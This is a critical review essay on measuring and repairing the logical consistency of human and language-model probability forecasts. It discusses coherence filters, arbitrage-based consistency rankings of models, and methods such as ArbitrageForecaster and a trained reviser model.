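A forecast can obey the laws of probability and still conflict with the forecaster's reasons. For example, someone might accept the arguments that England will lose a football tournament and reject the arguments that it will win, but put its chance of winning at 85%. In *Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting*, Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025) tested whether removing such forecasts improves accuracy.

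In their system, people vote on arguments for and against an event, and a formula turns the votes into a score between 0 and 1. Rejecting an argument for the event counts as accepting one against it. The score starts at 0.5, and if all the votes go against the event, each one halves it, so two votes reduce it to 0.125. The forecast must be below some threshold if the score is below 0.5, and above that threshold if the score is above 0.5. With a threshold of 50%, the forecast of 85% fails.

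The researchers collected forecasts from 169 visitors to a London festival in June 2024. They had no outcomes to check the forecasts against, so they used forecasts from the betting exchange Betfair and the forecasting site Metaculus as the standard. The table shows the average forecasts, with the number of people in brackets.

| Question | Outside forecast | Everyone | Passed, threshold of 50% | Passed, threshold at outside forecast |
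|---|---|---|---|---|
| England wins Euro 2024 | 20% | 38.1% (83) | 39.0% (31) | 34.9% (27) |
| Labour wins a majority | 95% | 60.7% (54) | 61.4% (25) | 63.3% (6) |
| Nvidia becomes the most profitable company | 80% | 59.8% (38) | 65.1% (20) | 77.0% (6) |

Removing the forecasts that failed moved the average closer to the outside forecast in five of the six cases. But this is weak evidence of greater accuracy, because the method that worked best used the outside forecast as its threshold. The outside forecast therefore helped to select the forecasts that the researchers then compared with it. On two questions, this selection left only six people.

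For language models, the researchers did use actual outcomes. They turned 595 questions from the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open into 2,923 statements, one for each possible answer. Four models, all small or old by today's standards, forecast whether each statement would come true, and also generated and rated arguments for and against it. The table shows how often the forecasts were right, with the share that passed the test in brackets.

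| Model | All forecasts | Passed, one argument per side | Passed, several arguments per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 80% (55%) | 81% (78%) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 75% | 78% (58%) | 75% (57%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 82% (44%) | 79% (71%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 80% (59%) | 73% (66%) |

The forecasts that passed were more accurate in seven of the eight cases and equally accurate in the other. However, the test only discarded forecasts and didn't correct any. It removed between a fifth and more than half of them, including many that were right. With one argument per side, about 53% of GPT-4o mini's discarded forecasts were correct, as were about 70% of the other models'.

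The high accuracy is also less impressive because most of the statements were probably false. If each question had no more than one right answer, someone who called all 2,923 statements false would have been right at least 80% of the time, about as often as the best filtered models. The test may have worked partly by removing incorrect "yes" forecasts.

Gorur and colleagues also asked whether people share this idea of coherence. They showed online participants a fictional forecaster's votes and forecast, and asked whether they agreed with the forecast. Only 46 of the 100 participants passed all the attention checks. Their judgements matched the coherence test in 96 of 184 cases (52%). They accepted 76 of the 128 forecasts that the test rejected. Their judgements matched the test somewhat more often when the debates were more complex.

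The researchers conclude that forecasting systems need to filter out incoherent opinions because people don't do so naturally. But participants may have had good reasons for forecasts that failed the test, because it gives the same initial strength to every argument a person accepts. Someone who accepts two minor arguments against an event and one decisive argument for it gets a score of 0.375, so a forecast of 60% fails even though it may be sensible.

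## Using consistency to rank language models as forecasters

If inconsistent answers can reveal that a person is guessing, they might also reveal which language models forecast badly. Several research groups have tested this by ranking models on consistency without changing the models' forecasts. They can produce such a ranking immediately, whereas ranking models by accuracy is slow and often inconclusive.

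Leading models are now so close in accuracy that telling them apart takes many outcomes. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared seven models' forecasts for 104 football matches and found no statistically significant differences. *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), from FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, describes a benchmark of 1,907 questions whose answers are already known. Models research each question in a saved copy of the web that stops at the date of the forecast. Even with that many questions, the scores of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 differed by only 0.0005, well within what chance could produce, and halving the margin of error would take four times as many questions.

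Past questions can't test long-range forecasting either. A ten-year forecast can be scored today only if the model makes it as of ten years ago, but the model's training data cover the years since.

### Writing questions with known relations

A consistency test needs sets of questions whose answers must follow a known rule. Paleka and colleagues began with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. They then used GPT-4o to turn these into related sets. It wrote a paraphrase of a single question and a question about the opposite event. It also combined two questions into new ones asking whether both events would happen, whether at least one would, and whether the second would happen if the first did.

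Combining questions at random produces strange ones, such as what SpaceX will be worth if Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%. So the researchers had a language model rate 2,000 possible combinations by how relevant their questions were to each other, and kept the best 200 for each check. The models being tested answered each question separately.

Andrews and Sarkar used share prices to avoid the risk of badly matched questions. They divided a stock's return on the next trading day into four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise. "Large" means at least about one standard deviation of the stock's recent returns. Each question is whether the return will land in any of a chosen set of ranges. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets, but the return cannot land in the set with no ranges and must land in the set with all four. Leaving out those two gives 14 questions whose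 logical relations are not in doubt.

### Calculating the arbitrage profit

In Andrews and Sarkar's example, the forecasts are 0.4000 for a small fall, 0.3833 for a small rise and 0.8167 for one or the other. If each forecast is the price in dollars of a ticket that pays $1 when its event happens, the combined ticket costs more than the two separate ones together. A bettor can profit by selling a third of the combined ticket and buying a third of each of the other two. Buying costs (0.4000 + 0.3833)/3 = $0.2611 and selling brings in 0.8167/3 = $0.2722. If the return is a small fall or a small rise, the bettor collects a third of a dollar on one ticket and pays out a third of a dollar on the combined one. Otherwise no ticket pays. The bettor keeps $0.0111 in every case, which is the profit per unit staked because the three stakes add up to one.

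With 14 forecasts, a computer has to search for the best combination of bets. It uses linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to linear limits. Andrews and Sarkar define the arbitrage profit as

max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the forecast for event i, and bᵢ is the stake on it, positive for buying and negative for selling. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens when the return falls in range j, and 0 otherwise. The sum is therefore the bettor's profit when the return falls in range j. The computer looks for the stakes that maximize the smallest of the four possible profits.

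Checking all the forecasts together can reveal contradictions that smaller checks miss. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election and a model gives each a 0.4 chance. Any two of these forecasts add up to 0.8, which is possible, but all three add up to 1.2. A bettor who sells one ticket on each candidate makes 0.2 on a total stake of 3. Andrews points out that if a model passes the full test, no further test of the same answers can show that they are irrational.

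Paleka and colleagues instead checked one small set of questions at a time. They imagined a bettor trading with a market maker whose prices follow a logarithmic rule. If a model gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 are also 0.1 away from adding up to one but give a profit of about 0.057. The logarithmic rule penalises discrepancies more heavily near 0 and 1, where a change of a few percentage points can multiply the odds.

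### Which checks track accuracy

Paleka and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with and without instructions to reason step by step. All eight are now several generations old. The table lists the ten checks and the correlation between inconsistency on each and the Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. P(B if A) is the probability of B assuming A happens.

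| Check | Rule | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Both | P(A and B) is at most P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Either | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
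| Both and either | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Second without first | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

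On the news questions, forecasters that did worse on the negation check were slightly more accurate, although negation is the most obvious check. The conditional check was a much better guide to accuracy.

One possible reason is that a model can easily pass some checks without knowing anything. A model that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten. It fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. It also fails the double conditional and "second without first". On the news questions, these three checks have the highest correlations. This fits what Karvetski and colleagues found with students, whose consistency was more informative when the researchers ignored the relation between a statement and its opposite. But on the questions from forecasting sites, "second without first" had a correlation of only 0.20, so this is at most a partial explanation.

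The correlation of 0.92 is also the highest of 40 that Paleka and colleagues calculated, using ten checks, two sets of questions and two measures of inconsistency. Picking the highest of so many results exaggerates the relationship, although the conditional check's four correlations were all between 0.69 and 0.92. The second measure compares each discrepancy with the random error of a forecaster who estimates probabilities by running a simulation many times. With all ten checks combined, it gave a correlation of 0.85 for the questions from forecasting sites and 0.66 for the news questions.

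The researchers also released 3,000 consistency checks built from 900 questions that resolve in 2028. Anyone can already use these checks to rank models. Once the outcomes are known, researchers can test whether a model's consistency years earlier predicted its accuracy. Questions that resolve within days or months can't show this.

### Separating models of similar accuracy

More recently, Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash, their 14 questions on each of 100 stock-days (one stock on one trading day) between August and December 2025. Arbitrage profit was about 100 times as high for the least consistent model as for the most consistent, but Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

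FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* ranks nine AI agents, language models that search the web before they answer, on the 1,430 yes-or-no questions in the benchmark that all nine had answered. To measure inconsistency, FutureSearch has another language model review each agent's forecasts in date order, change those that don't fit with related ones, and record how many percentage points it moved them.

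The two studies produced similar results. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the consistency and accuracy rankings were identical. "Separated" means that the difference between two systems was statistically significant.

| | Andrews and Sarkar | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Systems compared | 15 models | 9 agents |
| Rank correlation of consistency with accuracy | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Pairs separated by consistency | 101 of 105 | 26 of 36 |
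| Pairs separated by Brier score | 32 of 105 | 22 of 36 |

Consistency can distinguish more pairs of models than the Brier score can because it doesn't depend on outcomes, which involve a lot of luck. A 70% forecast can be right and still score badly if the event doesn't happen. This luck adds noise to the Brier score but doesn't change the discrepancies between a model's forecasts.

However, a measure can separate models precisely without measuring how accurately they forecast. The average length of a model's answers, for example, would probably separate most pairs too. The case for consistency rests on its correlation with accuracy, and that correlation comes mostly from pairs of models whose accuracy clearly differs. When consistency separates two models but the Brier score doesn't, neither study can show that the more consistent model is the better forecaster.

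This matters most in the middle of FutureSearch's ranking. Claude Opus 5 was the most consistent and most accurate of the nine agents, with an average change of 0.96 points per question, and Claude Sonnet 5 came last on both measures, with 2.04 points. The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy is 0.85 for all nine agents but 0.68 for the other seven. If the two measures were unrelated, seven agents would show a correlation at least that high about one time in 20. FutureSearch reasonably objects to judging consistency by an exact ranking, because the Brier scores can't establish one either. But this also means we can't yet confirm from the data that consistency can be used to choose between agents of the same generation, which is the use FutureSearch most wants.

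### Why the rankings might agree

Consistency and accuracy could be correlated simply because stronger models are better at most tasks. A newer model may have more knowledge of the world and also make fewer mistakes with probabilities, even if neither improvement causes the other. Consistency would then be a rough test of general ability, and many such tests already exist.

Paleka and colleagues provide some evidence that the link between consistency and accuracy reflects more than general model ability. They compared the forecasters' Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The correlation was 0.55 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 for news questions, both lower than the correlations between Brier scores and the ten consistency checks combined. They also left out forecasters with a Brier score above 0.25, whose inclusion would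 have made the link between consistency and accuracy look stronger. But they warn that they tested few forecasters and that part of the correlation comes from better models doing better on both measures.

The share-price result has a more specific explanation. Next-day returns are very hard to predict, so a good forecaster mainly needs to know how often returns fall in each range. The prompt lists the stock's last 60 daily returns, and a model that reports how often each range occurred is perfectly consistent and likely to be about as accurate as any other forecaster. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who always stated the correct frequencies would have an expected Brier score of about 0.205, close to the middle of the range of the 15 models' scores. The task resembles the turtle problems, where consistency was nearly the same as accuracy. The correlation of 0.91 may therefore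 be weak evidence about forecasts of elections or wars.

Memorization could also produce a correlation between consistency and accuracy. Several of the 15 models were trained on data from after the dates they were forecasting. A model that had memorized how a stock moved would be both accurate and consistent without any skill at forecasting. GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, could not have memorized these outcomes, because OpenAI released it before the first date being forecast.

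A similar question applies to FutureSearch's top agent, which uses Claude Opus 5. The benchmark's forecasts are made as of late April or May 2026, and the model's training data run to May 2026, later than those of any other model on the leaderboard. FutureSearch looked for signs that the model knew the outcomes and found none, but more recent general knowledge could still have helped.

The reviewing model complicates FutureSearch's result further, because it does more than enforce the laws of probability. In FutureSearch's example, an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These forecasts are logically consistent, but they imply an absurd 88% chance (7/8) that Russia will invade Austria if it invades any such country. The reviewer would raise the 8% slightly and lower the 7% a lot.

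Anyone who knows a little about European politics would lower the 7% without seeing the other forecast. The number of points moved therefore partly measures how much an agent disagrees with a well-informed reviewer, which would track accuracy even if consistency played no role. A fairer test would also have the reviewer revise each forecast alone, to show whether seeing related forecasts makes a difference. Agents that resemble the reviewer might also need fewer changes, and FutureSearch does not name the model it used for the review.

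FutureSearch also has a commercial interest in the result. Its *World Modeling* states that the same review is on by default in the forecasting service the company sells. The documentation adds that the reviewer leaves most of the benchmark's questions unchanged because they have no related questions, so the ranking depends on far fewer than 1,430 questions. The nine agents also use fewer than nine models, since GPT-5.5, for example, appears in two software frameworks. None of this makes the result wrong, but independent researchers should repeat the test with a stricter definition of inconsistency.

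### Irrelevant remarks and questions asked together

A model's consistency also depends on how people ask the questions. Andrews and Sarkar tested this with GPT-OSS-120B by adding a remark from the person requesting the forecast. Most of the seven remarks made the forecasts significantly less consistent, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a comment that the person's phone battery was at 70%. The forecasts were least consistent when the person expressed optimism about the stock or said that a complete novice's gut feeling was "around 70%". In the worst cases, the arbitrage profit was about ten times as high as without a remark.

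A stray number could do this by pulling both forecasts towards it. Suppose a model would give an event 20% and its opposite 80%, but the remark pulls each answer a tenth of the way towards 70%. The forecasts become 25% and 79%, which add up to 104%. To stay consistent, the model would have to raise one forecast and lower the other by the same amount. It can't coordinate them because it answers the questions in separate sessions.

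Giving the model useful information had mixed effects on consistency. Telling it how often past returns had fallen in each range made its forecasts more consistent, but telling it to do the counting itself made them much less consistent. Naming the company reduced consistency slightly, and adding a news headline reduced it a lot. A headline could still have made the forecasts more accurate, since it may contain real news about the company. Andrews and Sarkar report only the arbitrage profit for these variations, so their results don't show whether accuracy changed.

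The closest evidence on accuracy comes from a benchmark of prediction-market questions. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) gave five models a shorter, a longer and a reworded version of the usual prompt, and no model's Brier score changed by more than 0.010. However, all three versions were the same request in different words, and none contained distracting remarks.

Asking related questions together makes a model's forecasts more consistent, the opposite of what a stray remark does. Andrews and Sarkar almost removed the inconsistency by putting all 14 questions in one query. They also tried asking about two events at a time, which made GPT-OSS-120B more consistent when the events were opposites but less consistent when they were not so closely related.

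Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar change in three other models. They took questions about future events and added related ones, such as whether a film's rating would pass a higher or a lower threshold. When the models answered in separate chats, more than half of the sets of answers were inconsistent for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single chat, the share of inconsistent sets fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one in 30 for Google's smaller Gemma 4. The models could evidently apply the rules when they saw their earlier answers. Filbry and colleagues did not measure accuracy in this test, so the models may have become more consistent without forecasting any better.

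Consistency also stops being a useful way to rank models once they can make their probabilities add up. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, models forecast all the possible outcomes of an event together and saw the current market prices, which are already nearly consistent. For events with exactly one possible winner, all 21 models gave probabilities that added up to about 100% in 99.3% to 99.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest on this measure, but its Brier score of 0.303 was the worst in the study and worse than answering 50% every time.

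Yang and colleagues ran a second check on cases where one outcome implies another. For example, bitcoin can't be more likely to exceed $220,000 than $200,000. The scores varied more on this check, from 90.1% to 99.9%, but the published figures give a rank correlation with accuracy of only about 0.24, which could easily be due to chance. Grok-3-Mini had the lowest consistency score and was among the more accurate models. This check is cruder than arbitrage profit because it counts only how often forecasts are in the wrong order, not by how much. Even so, the strong correlations in the other studies don't extend to every way of asking for forecasts and scoring their consistency.

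The choice of questions can also affect the ranking. Adding questions to a set can never lower the arbitrage profit, because the bettor can ignore them. When Andrews and Sarkar added 16 questions about how two stocks would move together, the average profit rose by 0.0024, more than the entire profit in the original test. They caution that they haven't shown the models would rank the same if the questions were asked differently.

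### Whether forecasts can easily be consistent and wrong

FutureSearch argues that consistent but wrong forecasts are hard to produce. Each forecast must seem reasonable by itself, and the errors must fit together to describe a coherent world that differs from ours. Independent errors would rarely do this. FutureSearch concludes that if an agent's forecasts are individually reasonable, consistency is most of what remains to get right.

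Ranking forecasters by consistency depends heavily on the condition that each forecast be reasonable. Andrews and Sarkar's dogmatic forecaster, certain of a 150% rise, is perfectly consistent, and FutureSearch's example of an agent that always answers 50% passes simple consistency checks. FutureSearch can exclude such forecasters because it has already scored its agents on questions with known answers. No such record exists for 30-year questions, which FutureSearch names as a promising use for the method, so someone would have to judge which forecasts were reasonable without knowing how accurate they were.

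A single mistaken assumption can also produce coordinated errors. Suppose an agent wrongly predicts that a central bank will cut interest rates this year. It may then forecast cheaper mortgages, more house sales and a weaker currency. Each forecast is defensible and consistent with the others, but all of them may be wrong if the bank raises rates instead. An agent whose forecasts don't share an assumption about interest rates might contradict itself across questions and yet be more accurate overall.

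Different models may share such assumptions, and then comparing them doesn't help either. The seven models in *LLM-SoccerArena* made such similar football forecasts that averaging the forecasts improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 over the average model's. The models' individual scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546.

Developers can also easily game a ranking by consistency once they know someone is using it. Paleka and colleagues made GPT-4o mini more consistent on particular checks without reliably improving its accuracy. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a language model without special training removed every measured inconsistency from another model's forecasts but made their Brier score 4% worse. A ranking by consistency alone would have put the revised forecasts first.

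## Repairing inconsistent forecasts by language models

Researchers have tried several ways of making a language model's forecasts consistent after the model has made them. Some lowered the Brier score by almost a tenth, others raised it by nearly as much, and the most consistent forecasts were not the most accurate.

### Adjusting one forecast against related ones

Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, a system that reuses the imaginary bettor from their measure of inconsistency. When someone asks a question, the system writes related questions, such as whether the opposite will happen, and gets a separate forecast for each from an ordinary language model. It then finds the consistent set of probabilities that would earn the bettor the largest guaranteed profit against those forecasts. Its answer is the probability from this set for the original question.

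For a question and its opposite, ArbitrageForecaster's adjustment amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds. Suppose the model gives an event a 0.2 chance and its opposite 0.6, which implies 0.4 for the event. The odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. The square root of their product is 0.41, which makes the final forecast a probability of 0.29.

One round of this doesn't guarantee consistency, even on the check it targets. Suppose a model answers 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. After one round, the answer to the original question combines the first two answers, giving about 0.55, and the answer to the first paraphrase combines the second and third, giving about 0.65. Further rounds, each starting from the previous round's answers, average over a longer chain of paraphrases, so the averages for neighbouring questions overlap more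 and more. Paleka and colleagues proved that if the answers converge to a value between 0 and 1, the inconsistency shrinks to zero.

Applying all ten of their checks once takes 49 calls to a language model for each question. Four nested rounds would take 49⁴ calls, or almost six million, and cost about $2,500 per question even with the cheap GPT-4o mini. They therefore tried only three checks, mostly one at a time.

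The table shows the results on news questions after four rounds. Inconsistency is the average arbitrage profit. The expected-evidence check compares an event's probability with its probabilities if some other event does or doesn't happen. For this check, each round used a new related question.

| Checks targeted | Inconsistency on those checks | Inconsistency on all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
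| None (original forecasts) | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

The repair improved consistency on every check it targeted, but targeting negation made the forecasts less consistent overall. The share of question sets that failed the "both" check, which requires that two events together be no more likely than either alone, rose from 20% to 65%. Inconsistency on the conditional check, one of the best predictors of accuracy when the researchers ranked models, rose from 0.062 to 0.131.

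A drift towards 50% might explain part of this, since answering 50% to every question satisfies the negation check but not the conditional one. But it would also satisfy the "both" check, so something else must have gone wrong on that check.

In runs they call preliminary, Paleka and colleagues report no reliable gain in accuracy from the expected-evidence check. They had thought it would generally improve both accuracy and consistency, because it brings information about another event into the forecast. The figures in the table suggest such an improvement, but the Brier score rose in two of the four cases and fell in the other two.

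### Why the projection guarantee doesn't help

Moving forecasts to the nearest consistent set always reduces their total squared error, but it can make individual forecasts less accurate. ArbitrageForecaster adjusts a whole set of forecasts and returns only one of them, so the forecast it returns may be one that got worse.

If the forecasts are 0.2 for an event and 0.6 for its opposite, and the event doesn't happen, changing them to 0.29 and 0.71 lowers the squared error on the opposite question from 0.16 to 0.08 but raises it on the original question from 0.04 to 0.08. The total falls from 0.20 to 0.17, but the benchmark scores only the original question, where the error doubles.

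Predd and colleagues point out that when a panel makes the forecasts, their guarantee implies that a randomly selected member will improve on average. Similarly, a benchmark that scored a random question from each set would show an average gain from projection. But ArbitrageForecaster's original question is not chosen at random from its set. A language model wrote the other questions, and the forecasts for them may be worse.

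ArbitrageForecaster's guarantee concerns the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and the method doesn't choose the consistent set nearest in squared distance. In the example, the total logarithmic score improves by 0.05 whether or not the event happens. If it happens, though, the total squared error rises slightly, from 1.000 to 1.008. Moving to the nearest consistent set, 0.3 and 0.7, would have reduced it to 0.98.

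### When the nearest forecast spoils a correct one

Projection can be a crude repair even for a whole set of forecasts. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with an election in which a model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. The second event implies the first, so it can't be more likely. The nearest consistent forecasts are 0.45 and 0.45. The table shows how far the forecasts are from three possible pairs of true chances.

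| True chances | Squared distance at 0.40 and 0.50 | Squared distance at 0.45 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| 0.40 and 0.30 | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.025 |

If the true chances are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was exactly right and projection makes it worse, although the total squared error still falls from 0.040 to 0.025. Yuan and colleagues write that whether the change is an improvement "depends entirely" on the unknown true chances. This is true of each forecast separately but too strong for the two together, because projection always reduces their total error.

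Someone who knew which forecast to trust could do better than 0.45 and 0.45. Statisticians balancing national accounts face the same problem, and they use the quality of their sources to decide which figures to trust more. Language models offer another clue because they can explain their forecasts. In the example, the reasoning for one forecast might concern how the party nominates its candidate, and the reasoning for the other might concern the economy and the polls. Someone who read both explanations could notice that one relies on an old poll, or combine the evidence into a new estimate that differs from both forecasts.

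### Training a model to revise forecasts

Yuan and colleagues tested this idea by training one language model to revise another's forecasts. The forecaster, GPT-5.1, could search the web for articles published before each question's release. For each question, it gave a probability, a short explanation, and lists of reasons for and against.

The questions came from ForecastBench, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions that draws on prediction markets and on sources such as economic databases and share prices. For each one, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a cluster of related questions:

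- the opposite of the original question;
- alternatives which, together with the original, cover every possible outcome exactly once, where such a set made sense;
- a chain of questions in which each event implies the next, such as winning by at least 5%, 3% and 1%.

Another model discarded questions that didn't have the intended relation. The researchers then checked 50 remaining sets of each type by hand and found no mistakes. The average cluster had about seven questions, including the original.

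The reviser was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model. It read all the questions in a cluster with their forecasts and reasoning, and answered "yes" or "no" to each question. The revised forecast was the probability it gave to "yes" as a share of the total for "yes" and "no". Training adjusted the reviser to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

loss = 0.33 × Brier score + 0.34 × average squared change + 0.33 × inconsistency

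The Brier score covers only the original questions, because the researchers didn't look up the outcomes of the generated ones. The second term discourages large departures from GPT-5.1's forecasts. The third averages a penalty over all the relations in the data. Where probabilities should add up to one, the penalty is the squared difference between their sum and one. For a chain, it is five times the average amount by which neighbouring forecasts are out of order.

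Suppose GPT-5.1 assigns a probability of 0.6 to both an event and its opposite, and the event happens. Leaving the forecasts unchanged gives a loss of 0.33 × 0.16 + 0.33 × 0.04 = 0.066. Changing them to 0.5 and 0.5 removes the inconsistency but raises the loss to 0.086, because the forecast for the original question gets worse. Changing them to 0.7 and 0.3 instead lowers the loss to 0.047. The loss so rewards a reviser that can tell from the reasoning which forecast deserves more trust.

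The researchers trained the reviser on questions that ForecastBench released between March 2025 and February 2026. They tested it on 243 market questions and 1,344 dataset questions released between May and July 2026, after Qwen's release, and weighted the two groups equally.

They compared the reviser with five simpler methods. One replaced the forecasts in each cluster with the nearest consistent set. Another averaged ten separate GPT-5.1 forecasts of the same question, without using any related questions. A third moved each forecast towards the average of its cluster, and a fourth pushed forecasts away from 50%, because language models tend to be too cautious. For the fifth, they gave GPT-5.1 the questions, forecasts and rules for each cluster, but not the reasoning, and told it to produce consistent probabilities.

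In the table, "sums" refers to probabilities that should add up to one and "order" to chains of events. Negative percentages are improvements.

| Method | Brier score | Change in Brier score | Inconsistency in sums | Inconsistency in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 0.1517 | – | – | – |
| Trained reviser | 0.1375 | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1417 | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
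| Projection | 0.1474 | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Moving towards the cluster average | 0.1503 | −0.9% | −3% | −24% |
| Pushing away from 50% | 0.1542 | +1.7% | +28% | +5% |
| GPT-5.1 told to reconcile | 0.1577 | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Projection and GPT-5.1 both removed every inconsistency, but projection made the forecasts more accurate while GPT-5.1 made them less accurate. Projection changed the forecasts as little as possible. GPT-5.1 could choose any consistent set, and its instructions were to reassess each probability and not to make arbitrary adjustments merely for consistency. But it had none of the evidence from the original web searches, so it probably replaced researched forecasts with less informed guesses.

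Replacing inconsistent forecasts with consistent ones that aren't the nearest is not guaranteed to improve accuracy. In the election example, changing 0.40 and 0.50 to 0.30 and 0.20 would also remove the contradiction. But if the true chances were 0.50 and 0.40, this change would quadruple the forecasts' squared distance from the true chances, from 0.02 to 0.08.

The trained reviser was significantly more accurate than projection. It was also much more consistent than the average of ten runs and more accurate, but the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The two methods use roughly the same amount of compute, since the average needs ten forecasts per question and the reviser about seven.

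### Noise and badly forecast opposites

Plain averaging worked, which suggests that much of the inconsistency came from random variation. Averaging ten independent runs removes nine tenths of such variation. It reduced the squared discrepancy between questions and their opposites by 76%, which implies that about 85% of that discrepancy was random. Paraphrase repair in ArbitrageForecaster is also a kind of averaging, and it improved the Brier score by 5%, close to the 6.6% here.

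For sets of three or more alternatives, averaging reduced the squared discrepancy by only 21%. By the same calculation, about three quarters of the squared discrepancy was systematic. The sum of GPT-5.1's forecasts for these sets was typically off by about 0.47, and running the model more times would not have fixed that.

The data also suggest why repairing forecasts against their opposites can fail. GPT-5.1 had a Brier score of 0.1765 on the opposite questions, compared with 0.1517 on the originals. A consistent forecaster would have the same score on both. If each original forecast and its opposite moved to the nearest pair that adds up to one, both groups would have a Brier score equal to the average of the two, minus a quarter of the average squared discrepancy:

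(0.1517 + 0.1765)/2 − 0.0468/4 = 0.1524

Forecasts for the opposites would become much more accurate, and those for the original questions very slightly less accurate. If GPT-4o mini was also worse at forecasting opposites, this would help explain why ArbitrageForecaster's accuracy fell when it targeted negation. Projecting the whole cluster did better, presumably because it also used the alternatives and the chains.

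### Where the reviser's accuracy came from

Yuan and colleagues also tested versions of the reviser with one component removed or replaced. The last column gives the probability of a difference from the full version's Brier score at least as large as the one observed, if the two versions were really equally accurate.

| Version | Change in Brier score | Inconsistency in sums | Inconsistency in order | p-value |
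|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | −9.3% | −86% | −83% | – |
| No penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% | 0.70 |
| Ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% | 0.78 |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 as the reviser | −5.8% | −18% | −2% | 0.17 |
| No reasoning from the forecaster | −2.7% | −82% | −79% | 0.0002 |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from giving the reviser the forecaster's reasoning. Without that reasoning, the reviser still removed about four fifths of the inconsistency, but improved the Brier score no more than projection did. Removing the penalty for inconsistency did not change the reviser's accuracy. The reviser was also about as accurate when, instead of related questions, it was given ten answers to the same question with the reasoning behind each.

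The two trials of untrained GPT-5.1 fit this pattern. When it was given the reasoning but no instruction to be consistent, it improved the Brier score by 5.8% but left most contradictions in place. When it was given the consistency rules but not the reasoning, it removed every contradiction but made the forecasts 4.0% worse. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the trials don't isolate the effects of the reasoning and the rules.

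Yuan and colleagues conclude, somewhat differently, that all three ingredients (the related questions, the penalty and the reasoning) are necessary to improve both accuracy and consistency, and that the reasoning makes it possible to improve one without sacrificing the other. The results support this if the goal is to have both, since no alternative matched the full version on both measures. Decision-makers have good reason to want forecasts that don't contradict each other. But only the reasoning made a clear difference to accuracy. The penalty made the forecasts more consistent without measurably reducing their accuracy.

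These tests don't rule out that consistency helped. With about 1,600 test questions, a small contribution could go undetected. Each version also lacked only one component, and another may have compensated for it. The reviser without a penalty still saw the related questions, and the reviser with ten runs of one question was still penalized when its answers to that question differed.

The researchers did not train a reviser on a single forecast with its reasoning. That test would show how much of the gain came from learning from a year of outcomes which kinds of forecast tend to go wrong. The 5.8% improvement from untrained GPT-5.1 suggests that such learning doesn't explain all of the gain.

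### Repairing forecasts by stronger agents

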